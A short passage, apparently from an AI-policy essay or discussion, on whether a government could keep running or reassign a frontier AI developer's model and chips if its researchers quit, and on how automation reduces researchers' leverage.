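If researchers quit, the weights and computers would stay behind. Anyone who holds both can keep running the model, and officials could give the chips to a more cooperative developer. jhallard thinks a developer could start using another company's data center within weeks, though adopting its research methods would be much harder. He also expects researchers to lose leverage as AI takes over more of their work. A developer that depended on 15 executives and a largely automated laboratory would be easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers.

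The objection is strongest if the government wants the developer to keep producing leading models. It is much weaker if officials want to use an existing model for a few months or protect one from theft, since neither task requires many of the people who built the model.
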